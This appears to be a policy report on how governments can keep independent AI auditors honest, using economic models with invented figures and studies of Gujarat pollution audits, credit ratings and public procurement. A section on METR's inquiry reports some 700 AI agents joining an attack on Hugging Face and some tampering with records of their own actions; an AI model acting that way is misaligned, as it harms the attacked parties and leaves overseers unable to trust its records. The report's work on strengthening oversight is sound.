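Rewarding the auditor for each verified fault deters collusion even if nobody would ever discover the deal. A reward of €5m per fault would match the most the company could offer. In the report's running example, a thorough auditor finds a fault in 16% of audits and a cursory one in 6%, so thorough work would earn €0.5m more in rewards on average, exactly its extra cost. The buyer would pay a thorough auditor an average of €0.8m in rewards per audit and could cut the fixed fee from €0.9m to €0.1m. But the auditor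 would then lose €0.8m on each of the 84% of audits in which it finds nothing, and few non-profits could survive a run of safe models.

A large reward also tempts the auditor to exaggerate its findings or to threaten a company with a bad report, so someone has to verify each finding before the buyer pays.

### What an auditor has to lose

An auditor cannot lose more than its assets and future profits, however large the fine. If these are worth €3m, a €5m offer from the company it audits would exceed its loss even if exposure were certain. Government contracts add little to what an auditor could lose, since the average lot in the EU's AI tender is worth about €1.5m over three years. METR, with $71m in donors' commitments, has more to lose than most evaluators.

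A large accounting firm could pay a €50m fine, but governments may not want to impose one. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl points out that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000. He adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. Governments would have the same reason to spare one of the few organisations that can test a frontier model.

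The company is also more likely to offer future work, early access to a model or a good job than a bribe. These can be worth a lot to an auditor and cost the company very little. They require no false invoice, and the two sides may never discuss the exchange. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. She wondered what they avoid saying as a result.

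Small concessions are especially hard to prevent. As an invented example, suppose that calling a fault "moderate" instead of "serious" is worth €0.5m to the company, and there is a 1% chance of anyone proving the wording dishonest. To be deterred, the auditor would need to risk losing €50m, the same as if hiding a fault were worth €5m and had a 10% chance of exposure. Experts often disagree about how serious a fault is, so the chance of proving dishonesty may be even lower.

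### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on preventing such deals comes from factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had needed a yearly audit from a private auditor that they chose and paid.

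Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements, even though the existing rules looked strict. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, and a team could audit at most 15 plants a year. An auditing firm could not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

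All 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat took part. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules with four parts:

- *Assignment*: The researchers picked an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- *Central payment*: A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the average audit and a modest profit.
- *Re-checks*: Staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. The colleges never audited these plants themselves.
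- *Pay for accuracy*: In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of readings for that pollutant. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then took the mean of the two. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the re-check agreed, and a score of one meant that the auditor's readings were one standard deviation too high.

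Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, and many were suspiciously just below it. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors working under the new rules reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than those working under the old rules.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that these plants had cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits might have changed little if the regulator had ignored the results.

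In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two sets of rules, so it did not come from hiring better auditors. A public buyer could therefore choose a capable auditor and still get a false report if the incentives were wrong.

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because all the plants under the new rules got the same package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side. If plants could choose whether to rehire their auditors, an auditor under scrutiny would still gain from a reputation for leniency. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the tests would have reason to skip them. They also have some non-randomized evidence that the pay for accuracy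 helped in the second year.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average payment rose by 21,000, so the higher fee was not a large bonus for honesty. But a fee high enough to cover the work may have been necessary, as it would be for thorough AI auditors.

The results may not carry over fully to AI. An engineer in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by returning to the same outlet with the same equipment, but two competent teams might test a model in different ways and honestly reach different conclusions. Gujarat also had dozens of auditors that could do much the same job. A government that wanted a model tested for biological risks might have only three candidates, one of them already working inside the company.

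Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative to re-checks, by David Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something at random and sees whether the auditor reports it. This is like planting a fault in a real audit instead of in a licensing test. It would be difficult with AI because the company supplies the model and would therefore probably have to know about the fault, and it could warn the auditor. A government would need its own copy of the model, or help from a few people at the company who could keep the secret.

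### When auditors compete to please the company

Competition among auditors helps a public buyer when they compete for the buyer's approval, but it can do harm when they compete for the approval of the people they examine. Victor Bennett and colleagues found such harm in a 2013 study of vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers chose the garage that tested their car. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more of the cars they tested, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

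Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found something similar in 2011 among credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. As Fitch grew into a serious rival to Standard & Poor's and Moody's, those two agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

Neither study randomly assigned competition, so other differences between markets could explain part of the pattern. But Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that makes the commercial explanation more convincing. One study found that ratings from borrower-paid and investor-paid agencies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Another found that an agency's internal surveillance staff judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented rating team.

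These findings limit when a fixed fee is useful. A fixed fee can encourage auditors to compete on quality, but if the audited company chooses the auditor, auditors may compete to offer quick, favorable reports instead. A fixed fee is safer when a public body chooses the auditor.

### Who paid for the Hugging Face inquiry

An auditor can become dependent on the company it audits without taking a fee, as METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows. Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee, but OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 of computing credits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

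The credits gave METR little incentive to favour OpenAI, since METR spent them on the inquiry. But OpenAI could have limited the investigation by providing fewer. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Stan notes that they used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. There is no sign that the model skewed its analysis in favour of related models, but a public buyer would do better to use a model from another company.

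OpenAI also had a large say in what the public learned. It set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. According to Redwood Research, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

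Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They said these concerns affected their judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The report was unflattering to OpenAI. It described about 700 agents joining an attack and some of them tampering with records of their own actions. If the investigators softened anything, they probably softened the wording or emphasis, but an outsider would need the private version to check.

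Their motive also does not fit the usual model well. They wanted companies to keep letting investigators in because they thought this would make AI safer. A high enough fine may keep an auditor honest if it cares only about money, but a fine does little to deter one that softens a report to protect future safety work. A legal right to investigate would help more, because the next inquiry would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

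### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on a company's employees, who know where to look and can tell them if something is missing. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

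Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He suspected he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

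OpenAI gives a different account. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company would not give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

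The public evidence does not show who is right, OpenAI or the three safety researchers it fired. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and employees sometimes do not know everything an investigation found. But the researchers cannot answer an accusation that OpenAI has not specified. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi leans towards the researchers, mainly because of OpenAI's record, but accepts that the company could have good reasons that it cannot easily share.

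The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to withdraw from METR. That did not happen, and METR was among the four organisations in the programme that OpenAI announced in November. The researchers also worried that colleagues would become afraid to talk to outsiders, which is harder to check. If they did, the chance of exposure in the side-deal condition would fall, because a frightened employee is less likely to tell an auditor about missing evidence.

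The three had asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A public buyer could put such rules into the audit contract. The contract could list the subjects staff may discuss with the auditor, give them a confidential way to reach it, and require the company to tell the buyer if it disciplines anyone for doing so. The company could still protect its secrets, but it would be harder for it to punish staff for cooperating with the auditor by calling their cooperation a leak.

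### Embedded evaluators and personal ties

An embedded evaluator works alongside the people it is judging, often for months. It sees more than a visiting evaluator would, but it also has more time to become friendly with the staff and more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. The evaluator may also have other business with the company. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluators and has a separate partnership with it to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that the companies did not address the potential conflict in their press releases.

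An evaluator that accepts no fees can still have ties to the companies it evaluates. METR disclosed that free access to products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. It works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

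A public buyer would struggle to find experts with no such ties. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A buyer therefore can't avoid ties between co-authors and former colleagues, but it can keep someone from judging a close friend's work and ask a second person to review the conclusions.

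Koivula and Tlaie warn that evaluators recruited from AI companies may still own shares in those companies, which they often cannot sell for some time. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator with €1m of shares would lose €50,000 if their honest report cut the company's value by 5%. Shareholdings are easier to deal with than friendships, because the buyer can exclude the evaluator from audits of that company while still using them for others.

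Companies can also pressure auditors by limiting their time. SecureBio agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days and got four, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary industry standard. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies "have all the bargaining power". A company that wants a clean report may get one by leaving the auditor too little time to find problems, though a short deadline does not prove collusion.

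### Changing who picks and pays

Having a public body assign the auditor has the best evidence of any remedy for collusion. The November report in California raised this possibility, and the state could try it by choosing at random among auditors with the right specialty.

With so few auditors, however, the assignment might not be very random. If three firms can test for biological risks and two have conflicts of interest, the company will know in advance which firm will audit it. It can then promise that firm future rewards for a favorable audit before the work begins. The regulator would also have to require the company to cooperate, because the company might not willingly give access to an auditor it doesn't want.

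Requiring assessments by law also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. This can make it harder for assessors to persuade the company to make deeper changes. His warning is fair, but when audits are voluntary, an auditor can lose its access if it pushes for changes the company does not want.

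With a pooled fund, companies would no longer pay their auditors directly, and the state would not have to run the audits. Koivula and Tlaie want leading AI companies to pay into a common fund that picks and pays the auditors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10m to $50m each, which they compare with the fees that large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. Anthropic supports pooled or government funding in the long term, according to CNBC.

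If five companies contribute equally to an audit fund, one that withdraws after a harsh report takes away a fifth of the money, whereas an auditor with a single client would lose all its funding. But voluntary contributors could still threaten to leave together, and they share an interest in audits that are not too demanding. A compulsory levy and a board with an outside majority would make the fund harder to influence.

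When a public body pays the auditor, the audited company cannot use the fee to influence the auditor, but it can still offer or withhold access, computing credits and jobs. The public body should supply the computing itself and use whatever legal powers it has to obtain access, including a minimum number of days for testing.

Giving several auditors equal access would also make collusion more expensive for the company. In a recent letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators called for standards for independent evaluators. They suggested that companies admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as their own safety staff, and let them keep full control over what they write. If three auditors find the same fault, the company has to bribe all three to hide it. In the illustration with €5m at stake, a 10% chance of exposure and no reward, a potential loss of about €17m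 would be enough to deter each auditor, instead of €50m. Each would also have to trust the other two to keep quiet.

### Rotation, job bans and other services

Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can work with the same company. Koivula and Tlaie propose it for AI, following the rules for listed companies in the United Kingdom. Rotation can increase the chance of exposing collusion because a new auditor may notice what its predecessor missed.

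Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation is weak on its own. The three-year limit was already in force when 29% of readings were false passes. A lenient auditor that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to attract another. In AI, two auditors might also rotate between the same two companies, each knowing that the other would soon review its work. Rotation works better if a public body chooses the next auditor.

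A cooling-off period stops an evaluator from taking a job at the audited company soon after the audit. A year's delay makes an informal promise of a job less valuable, because the company may change its plans or forget the favour. But an evaluator who expects to spend 20 years in the industry may be willing to wait. Long bans would make it harder to recruit evaluators, who are already scarce, because many might later want to work for a developer.

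A short ban on taking a job at the audited company, limited to the people who wrote the report and with pay while they wait, would probably be a reasonable compromise. The final version of California's registry law bars job-seeking only during the audit, so it does little about offers made soon afterwards. A public buyer could require a longer period in its own contract.

Banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit addresses the conflict of interest that made Arthur Andersen notorious. A consulting firm that earns €20m a year from helping a developer sell its products and €1m from auditing it can't be expected to put the audit first. American laws passed after Enron and the 2008 financial crisis restrict the other services that auditors and credit-rating agencies may offer to the companies they examine.

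In AI, the ban would mostly affect large firms such as Accenture, which might give up the audit and keep the consulting. The buyer would then lose a well-staffed bidder, but it should not have trusted that firm to judge its own consulting client. The ban would do little about METR's ties to developers, because METR does not sell them consulting and depends on them mainly for access.

### Would licensed auditors become lenient?

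Scholl thinks a market of licensed auditors would favour speed and low cost over safety. He is criticising two similar proposals, one from Fathom and one from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who described theirs in 2023 and have since updated it. In both, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private bodies to verify them. Developers that choose to be certified by one of these bodies receive some protection from lawsuits.

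Scholl's main evidence is the credit-rating agencies. They also had government approval, and they took payment from the banks whose products they rated. A bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency, so a strict agency would lose business immediately. Any penalty for leniency would come about a decade later and would not threaten the agency's survival. Scholl concludes that an auditor in the same position would do the least that its licence allows.

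Scholl does not expect customers to prevent collusion. People who buy a building want strict fire inspections because they might be inside when it burns, but a business that buys an AI model may be happy with light testing, since much of the damage from a serious failure could fall on other people.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive and a supporter of licensing, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". His solution is that the government can take away an auditor's licence. An auditor that expects many years of profitable work has good reason to protect its licence if the government notices failures quickly.

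Delay makes this threat much weaker. In the side-deal illustration, a 50% chance of being exposed and losing €10m is just enough to prevent a deal worth €5m. If the loss comes ten years later and the auditor discounts future money by 10% a year, €10m is worth only about €3.9m today. The expected loss is then about €1.9m, so the auditor would accept the deal. Frequent re-checks would make the threat of losing a licence a much stronger deterrent, because the state could discover a careless auditor without waiting for a disaster.

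Hadfield and Clark's version of regulatory markets offers another answer to collusion by letting the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer. According to Scholl, Fathom's version gives the auditor no such power, so a dissatisfied auditor can only drop the client and lose the income. Penalties would give the auditor more options, but it would still hesitate to use them if the developer could switch to a more lenient auditor.

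Freedman also argues that independent verifiers could keep technical facts separate from political decisions. Scholl finds this fanciful and notes that solid evidence on vaccine safety has not kept vaccines out of politics. An auditor that is independent of the company may still face pressure from a government, especially if the government can revoke its licence. Clear published grounds for revocation and a right of appeal would offer some protection.

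Scholl accepts that random assignment would deal with shopping for lenient auditors, but says it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve safety tests. This seems too pessimistic. A regulator could assign more audits to auditors that do well in re-checks and planted-fault tests, so that they compete to find faults rather than to please developers. Gujarat's accuracy payments worked on a similar principle, although each auditor's share of the industrial plants depended on how many teams it had.

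Scholl's criticism is strongest where developers can choose among licensed auditors or decline to use one. California's current law allows both. Hadfield helped prepare the November report that raised the idea of assigning auditors. She may still support regulatory markets, and a state could combine the two ideas by licensing private auditors and assigning them to developers.

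## The trade-off between monitoring and competition

A public buyer can lower the price of an audit by getting more firms to compete for it. But competition also reduces the profit each auditor can expect from future contracts, so auditors have less to lose if they are caught doing poor work. The buyer can compensate by checking the work more often, but this costs money and takes up experts who could otherwise be doing audits.

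### How much profit keeps an auditor careful

Suppose a government buys one audit a year at a fixed fee, and each of n auditors has a 1/n chance of getting the contract. A careful audit earns the auditor a profit of m, and cutting corners adds s to that profit. If an auditor cuts corners, the government finds out with probability q and then never hires that auditor again. A euro of profit next year is worth d euros today.

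An auditor that stays in the pool expects to earn m/n a year. All its future work is therefore worth

V = (m/n) × (d + d² + d³ + …) = (m/n) × d/(1 − d)

Cutting corners gains s now and puts V at risk with probability q. Careful work pays only if qV is at least s, which means

m ≥ s·n·(1 − d)/(d·q)

In the report's running example, a thorough audit costs €0.9m and a cursory one €0.4m, so s is €0.5m. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

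| Illustration (invented figures) | Profit needed per audit | Fee | Buyer's net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 auditors, 50% chance of discovery | €0.22m | €1.12m | €0.80m |
| 6 auditors, 50% chance of discovery | €0.67m | €1.57m | €0.35m |
| 6 auditors, 25% chance of discovery | €1.33m | €2.23m | –€0.31m |

With six auditors and a 50% chance of discovery, the buyer is barely better off than if it knowingly bought a cursory audit for €0.4m, which would net it €0.32m. If the chance of discovery falls to 25%, the buyer should stop trying to buy thorough audits.

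An ordinary tender would not produce these fees, because six equally good auditors would bid the price down to about €0.9m. At that price they would make no profit, and each would gain by cutting corners. The buyer therefore has to fix the fee or reject bids so low that the auditor would have no profit to lose.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

- *The ban is permanent.* With a five-year ban, the longest Britain allows for bid-rigging, two auditors would need a profit of €0.54m each time instead of €0.22m.
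- *The buyer carries out the ban.* If auditors think there is only an even chance that it will, the profit needed doubles. A buyer with two auditors may well hesitate, because banning one gives the other a monopoly.
- *The buyer never bans a careful auditor by mistake.* If a careful audit has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, two auditors would need about €0.30m, and the buyer would lose a good auditor once in every 20 audits on average.
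- *There is one audit a year.* If several governments pooled their purchases and bought three, six auditors would have the same prospects as two do with one, and €0.22m would be enough.
- *Auditors care only about money.* A non-profit that wants AI to be safe might work carefully for no profit at all, though it would still need enough money to cover the work.

Pooling looks like the most useful of these for AI audits because it lets a government keep more auditors in the market without paying each of them more.

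### The price of a good reputation

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out this logic for ordinary goods by asking when a firm would keep a promise of high quality that no court could enforce. They assumed that a firm that cheats cannot come back under a new name, and that customers share information freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them.

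They found that even then, firms always cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good work. To prevent cheating, the price has to stay far enough above the costs a firm could recover by leaving the market. If a firm cannot expand its sales when it cheats, their condition is the same as the one above with a single supplier and certain discovery. The yearly profit must at least match the interest on the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler credit an early version of the idea to Adam Smith, who noted in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals.

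Their assumptions fit AI audits badly. Governments do not share their opinions of auditors, as the British contract notices show, so an auditor dropped by one government could still find work with another. The staff of a banned auditor could also start a new firm. Klein and Leffler note that poorer communication among customers raises the premium, because a cheating firm keeps its sales for longer. A shared register of re-check results that named both the firm and its lead staff would therefore save governments money and warn them about bad auditors.

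A high price attracts new firms that want a share of the profit. Klein and Leffler argue that firms then compete by spending on things that would be worthless to them if they left the business, such as advertising. This spending uses up the extra profit, but it also reassures customers, because a firm that cheated would lose its investment. For an AI auditor, a private set of tests that no other firm could use would be this kind of investment, but computers would not, since the auditor could sell them.

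Buyers can get careful work in other ways than paying a premium, and some may be better. The economist MacLeod compares ways to enforce incomplete contracts and concludes that repeat business is not generally the most efficient, and that pay for performance and better law can often achieve more. In the illustration, an auditor could put up a deposit of s/q (€1m if the chance of discovery is 50%) and lose it if the buyer finds that it cut corners. The deposit would keep the auditor careful without any extra profit, however many rivals it had. But a small non-profit could hardly tie up €1m for each audit, and the buyer would need solid proof before keeping the money.

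### A small pool can also form a ring

If having fewer auditors makes careful work cheaper to sustain, the buyer has a reason to limit their number. *Reputation and Collusion in Procurement* (Calzolari and Spagnolo, 2006) studies a buyer that purchases repeatedly and cares about a kind of quality it cannot write into a contract. The buyer invites only a few suppliers and threatens to replace any that perform badly. The paper finds a general trade-off, because the arrangements that give suppliers a reputation worth protecting also help them collude.

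Auditors patient enough to protect their reputation for careful work are also patient enough to keep an agreement on prices. In the illustration, suppose a ring of n equal firms picks the winner of each contract at random. A firm that undercuts the chosen winner gains one contract's profit now but loses its share of all later profit. With a discount factor of d, that share is worth the profit on d/(1 − d) contracts, divided by n. If d is 0.9, d/(1 − d) is nine, so a ring of up to nine firms could hold together.

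In a later paper, *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening*, Calzolari and Spagnolo add that the trade-off may disappear when the quality that a contract cannot cover matters a great deal, because collusion helps the buyer to enforce good performance. Suppose two auditors collude and charge €1.2m. Each earns a profit of €0.3m per audit, which is more than the €0.22m needed to keep it careful, and the buyer nets €0.72m. If they had competed the price down to €0.9m and audited carelessly, the buyer would have lost €0.18m.

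This should not reassure a public buyer much. It could pay the €0.22m openly and net €0.80m, without breaking the law or depending on the ring's restraint. The two auditors might also agree to do cursory work and keep quiet about each other. This is a serious danger if the buyer asks pool members to re-check one another, since each would soon need a favour in return. A government institute, or experts who do not bid for the audits, should do the re-checks.

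Limiting the pool also helps only if the buyer has bargaining power. Calzolari, Felli and colleagues (2019) studied relationships between German carmakers and their suppliers. Buyers got more investment and more intense competition among suppliers where there was more trust, but only if the buyer had the bargaining power. A government with two possible biology evaluators, both in demand from AI companies, is more like the carmakers without that power.

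### Advertising American defence contracts

*Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) measures what happens when a buyer attracts more bidders. American officials must advertise a contract on a government website if they expect it to cost more than $25,000, with some exceptions. The study compares Defense Department contracts just above and below that threshold. It covers about 86,000 fixed-price contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000, signed in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. Nearly all went to the lowest acceptable bid.

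Officials advertised about 30% of contracts just below the threshold and 50% just above it. Carril and colleagues used this jump to estimate that advertising a contract raised the number of bids by roughly 60% and lowered the price by 6%. Winners were also farther away and less often small businesses, so the new bidders were serious competitors.

However, the work got worse. Among firms with enough contracts to compare, advertising raised the share of contracts with cost overruns by 7.6 percentage points and the share with delays by five points. When the researchers compared each firm's advertised contracts with its other ones, the effect on overruns shrank to 2.2 points and the effect on delays vanished, and neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the decline therefore came from different firms winning rather than from the same firms working less carefully.

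This evidence fits adverse selection much better than the reputation argument. It suggests that a government opening up its AI audits to competition should worry first about who wins them, which is a reason to test bidders beforehand. But it is only a weak test of the formula, because losing a $25,000 contract, or the chance of another, is a small threat to most firms, and the data contain few cases in which a supplier's whole future with the buyer was at stake.

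The effects also varied with the kind of purchase. Carril and colleagues ranked products by complexity, using the average cost overrun on smaller contracts for the same products. Fuel and timber were among the simplest and medical services among the most complex. Advertising cut prices by 4% for the simplest quarter of products and 9.6% for the most complex quarter, but it clearly increased overruns and delays only for the most complex quarter. In the model they built from the data, the extra costs for those products outweigh the lower price. They estimate that advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones would save 1.5% of the cost of these contracts, or $104m a year.

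A buyer of AI tests could apply the same rule by using open tenders for running existing benchmarks and inviting a short list of firms to bid for adversarial testing, which is much more complex. But the study measured delays and overruns, and an auditor can avoid both by doing cursory work. The study also left out research and development contracts, which some AI evaluations resemble.

Carril and colleagues discuss an earlier Italian study, by Decio Coviello and Mario Mariniello, which found that publicity lowered prices without causing more delays. But the Italian contracts used the average-bid rule, which discards very low bids, and already attracted about 36 bidders each. The American contracts averaged 3.5 bidders, about as many as the chemistry and biology contracts for AI tests.

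### Letting Italian officials choose whom to invite

If advertising brings in worse firms, officials might do better by inviting firms they know, but they might also use invitations to favour their friends. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2013) looked for evidence of both effects in Italian public works. Officials nearly always had to hold an open auction for contracts worth more than €300,000. For smaller contracts, they could more easily restrict the auction to invited firms, though they had to invite at least 15.

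Their early draft used 12,136 projects worth between €200,000 and €500,000, auctioned from 2000 to 2005. Officials seem to have pushed many road projects just under the threshold, perhaps by splitting them in two, so the researchers concentrated on buildings, which are harder to split.

Giving buyers more discretion made the same firm significantly more likely to win from the same buyer again, according to their later summary for VoxEU. The other results do not clearly point to favouritism. Discretion did not change the number of bidders, the winning discount or the cost overruns in the main sample. Some results suggested longer delays, but these did not hold up in further tests, and a comparison closer to the threshold suggested faster work. Repeat winners also delivered sooner, and firms with better past performance were more likely to win other contracts.

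Coviello and colleagues argue that a supplier that plans to bribe an official into accepting poor work can bid very low, so it may win even an honest open auction. Taking away officials' freedom to choose suppliers does little good if nobody checks the work afterwards. An auditor that expects favours from the audited company can underbid honest rivals in the same way.

The Italian results support letting a public buyer reward good past work, but they do not show that a pool of two or three firms is safe. An official who must invite 15 firms cannot hand the contract to a friend as easily as one who invites only two or three. The study also warns that discretion might do more harm than good in other countries.

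### How audits made Chilean officials avoid auctions

Monitoring can also reduce competition directly. In Chile, audits led public bodies to use auctions less. *Distortion by Audit* compared bodies just above and below the cut-offs that the national comptroller used to choose whom to audit. Audited bodies cut back most on auctions with more than three bidders and relied more on direct contracts that required only one quote. Officials justified more than half of the shift by citing an emergency.

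The reason is the auditors' checklist, which contained 53 possible checks focused on auctions and only four to seven for a direct contract. If an official had a 1% chance of making a mistake on each check (a made-up figure for illustration), an auction would have a 41% chance of at least one infraction and a direct contract at most 7%. Formal penalties were rare, but 73% of surveyed officials rated the overall consequences of an infraction as at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year.

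The same could happen to the auditors of AI systems. Adversarial testing involves many more decisions than running a benchmark, so an inspector with a checklist would find more to criticise. Auditors would learn to propose simple tests with tidy records. Inspectors who re-check an audit should therefore look for anything important the auditor missed, and compare auditors that did the same kind of work. The Chilean study suggests similar remedies, such as changing the checklists or adjusting the penalties and the chance of an audit for each type of purchase.

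### England's local audits

Council audits in England have gone from cheap to expensive within about a decade. Until 2015 a national body, the Audit Commission, appointed councils' auditors, and for most of its existence it employed many of them itself. The government announced its abolition in 2010. In 2012 the Commission transferred its in-house audit work to private firms and cut its standard fees by up to 40%. Fees were cut by a further 25% for the 2015/16 accounts and 23% for 2018/19. A council that received all three cuts in full would have seen a £100,000 fee fall to about £35,000.

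PSAA, which now appoints most councils' auditors, made the last of these cuts after its 2017 tender. Five firms won the main contracts. KPMG, until then a large auditor of councils, was not among them, and Deloitte and BDO held no contracts after the next round in 2022.

Audits soon began to run late. The share finished on time fell from about 60% for 2018/19 to 9% for 2020/21 and 1% for 2022/23. Sir Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government in 2020, concluded that fees were at least 25% too low for the work the rules required.

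The delays had other causes besides low fees. After some large corporate failures, the accounting regulator had started to demand more evidence from auditors, including on the value of councils' land and buildings. Councils had lost finance staff and often produced poor draft accounts, and then the pandemic began. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how many of the delays low fees caused.

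The trade-off can explain this combination, however. The government had made the work less profitable, while its regulator had made poor audits easier to detect. An auditor in that position can't safely save money by doing less on each audit, but it can move staff to better-paid private work and delay the council's audit, or stop auditing councils. AI auditors would have the same choice, since the companies they examine also want to hire them. A government that pays poorly and checks strictly might therefore get few bad audits, but also few audits overall.

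Reversing the cuts was also expensive. When PSAA sought new bids in 2022, total fees rose by about 150% from the 2023/24 accounts. Higher fees could not quickly produce more qualified auditors, and PSAA still had little practical ability to remove a poor performer. In 2024 the government set final dates for the overdue audits. Auditors that ran out of time issued "disclaimers", statements that they had too little evidence to give an opinion. Hundreds of public bodies cleared their backlog this way, without anybody properly checking the accounts.

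The reform under way in 2026 brings back much of the old system. A bill introduced in July 2025 proposed a Local Audit Office to appoint auditors, manage their contracts and oversee quality. The government also plans to have some public auditors alongside the private firms. If these auditors are put in place, they could step in when the office dismisses a firm, a backup that PSAA lacks. A small staff of government AI testers could provide the same backup for a buyer that depends on two or three outside evaluators.

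### Two auditors on one system

The most obvious way to monitor an auditor is to hire a second one to audit the same model. In the illustration, two thorough auditors working independently would find an existing fault 96% of the time instead of 80%. The extra 16 percentage points are worth €0.38m, but the second audit costs €0.9m. A second full audit would be worth its cost only if finding the fault were worth more than about €28m, or if the model were much more likely to have a fault.

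Comparing the two final reports is also a poor way to catch a cursory auditor, because most models in the illustration have no serious fault and both auditors correctly report none. A thorough auditor finds a fault that its partner missed in only 11% of audits if the partner was cursory, and in 3% if the partner was also thorough. If the buyer bans any auditor whose partner finds a fault it missed, and each auditor can expect work every second year, each would need a profit of about €1.6m per audit for the threat of a ban to keep it thorough. Comparing the auditors' logs and hours would reveal much more.

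A duplicate audit also requires the company to give two teams access and answer two sets of questions. If only three organisations can test for biological risks, auditing a model twice occupies two of them and leaves one for every other government and company. Two auditors that share a laboratory or tests may also miss the same fault. Duplicate audits make most sense for the few models where a missed fault would be disastrous and the buyer would otherwise have to rely on one team's judgement.

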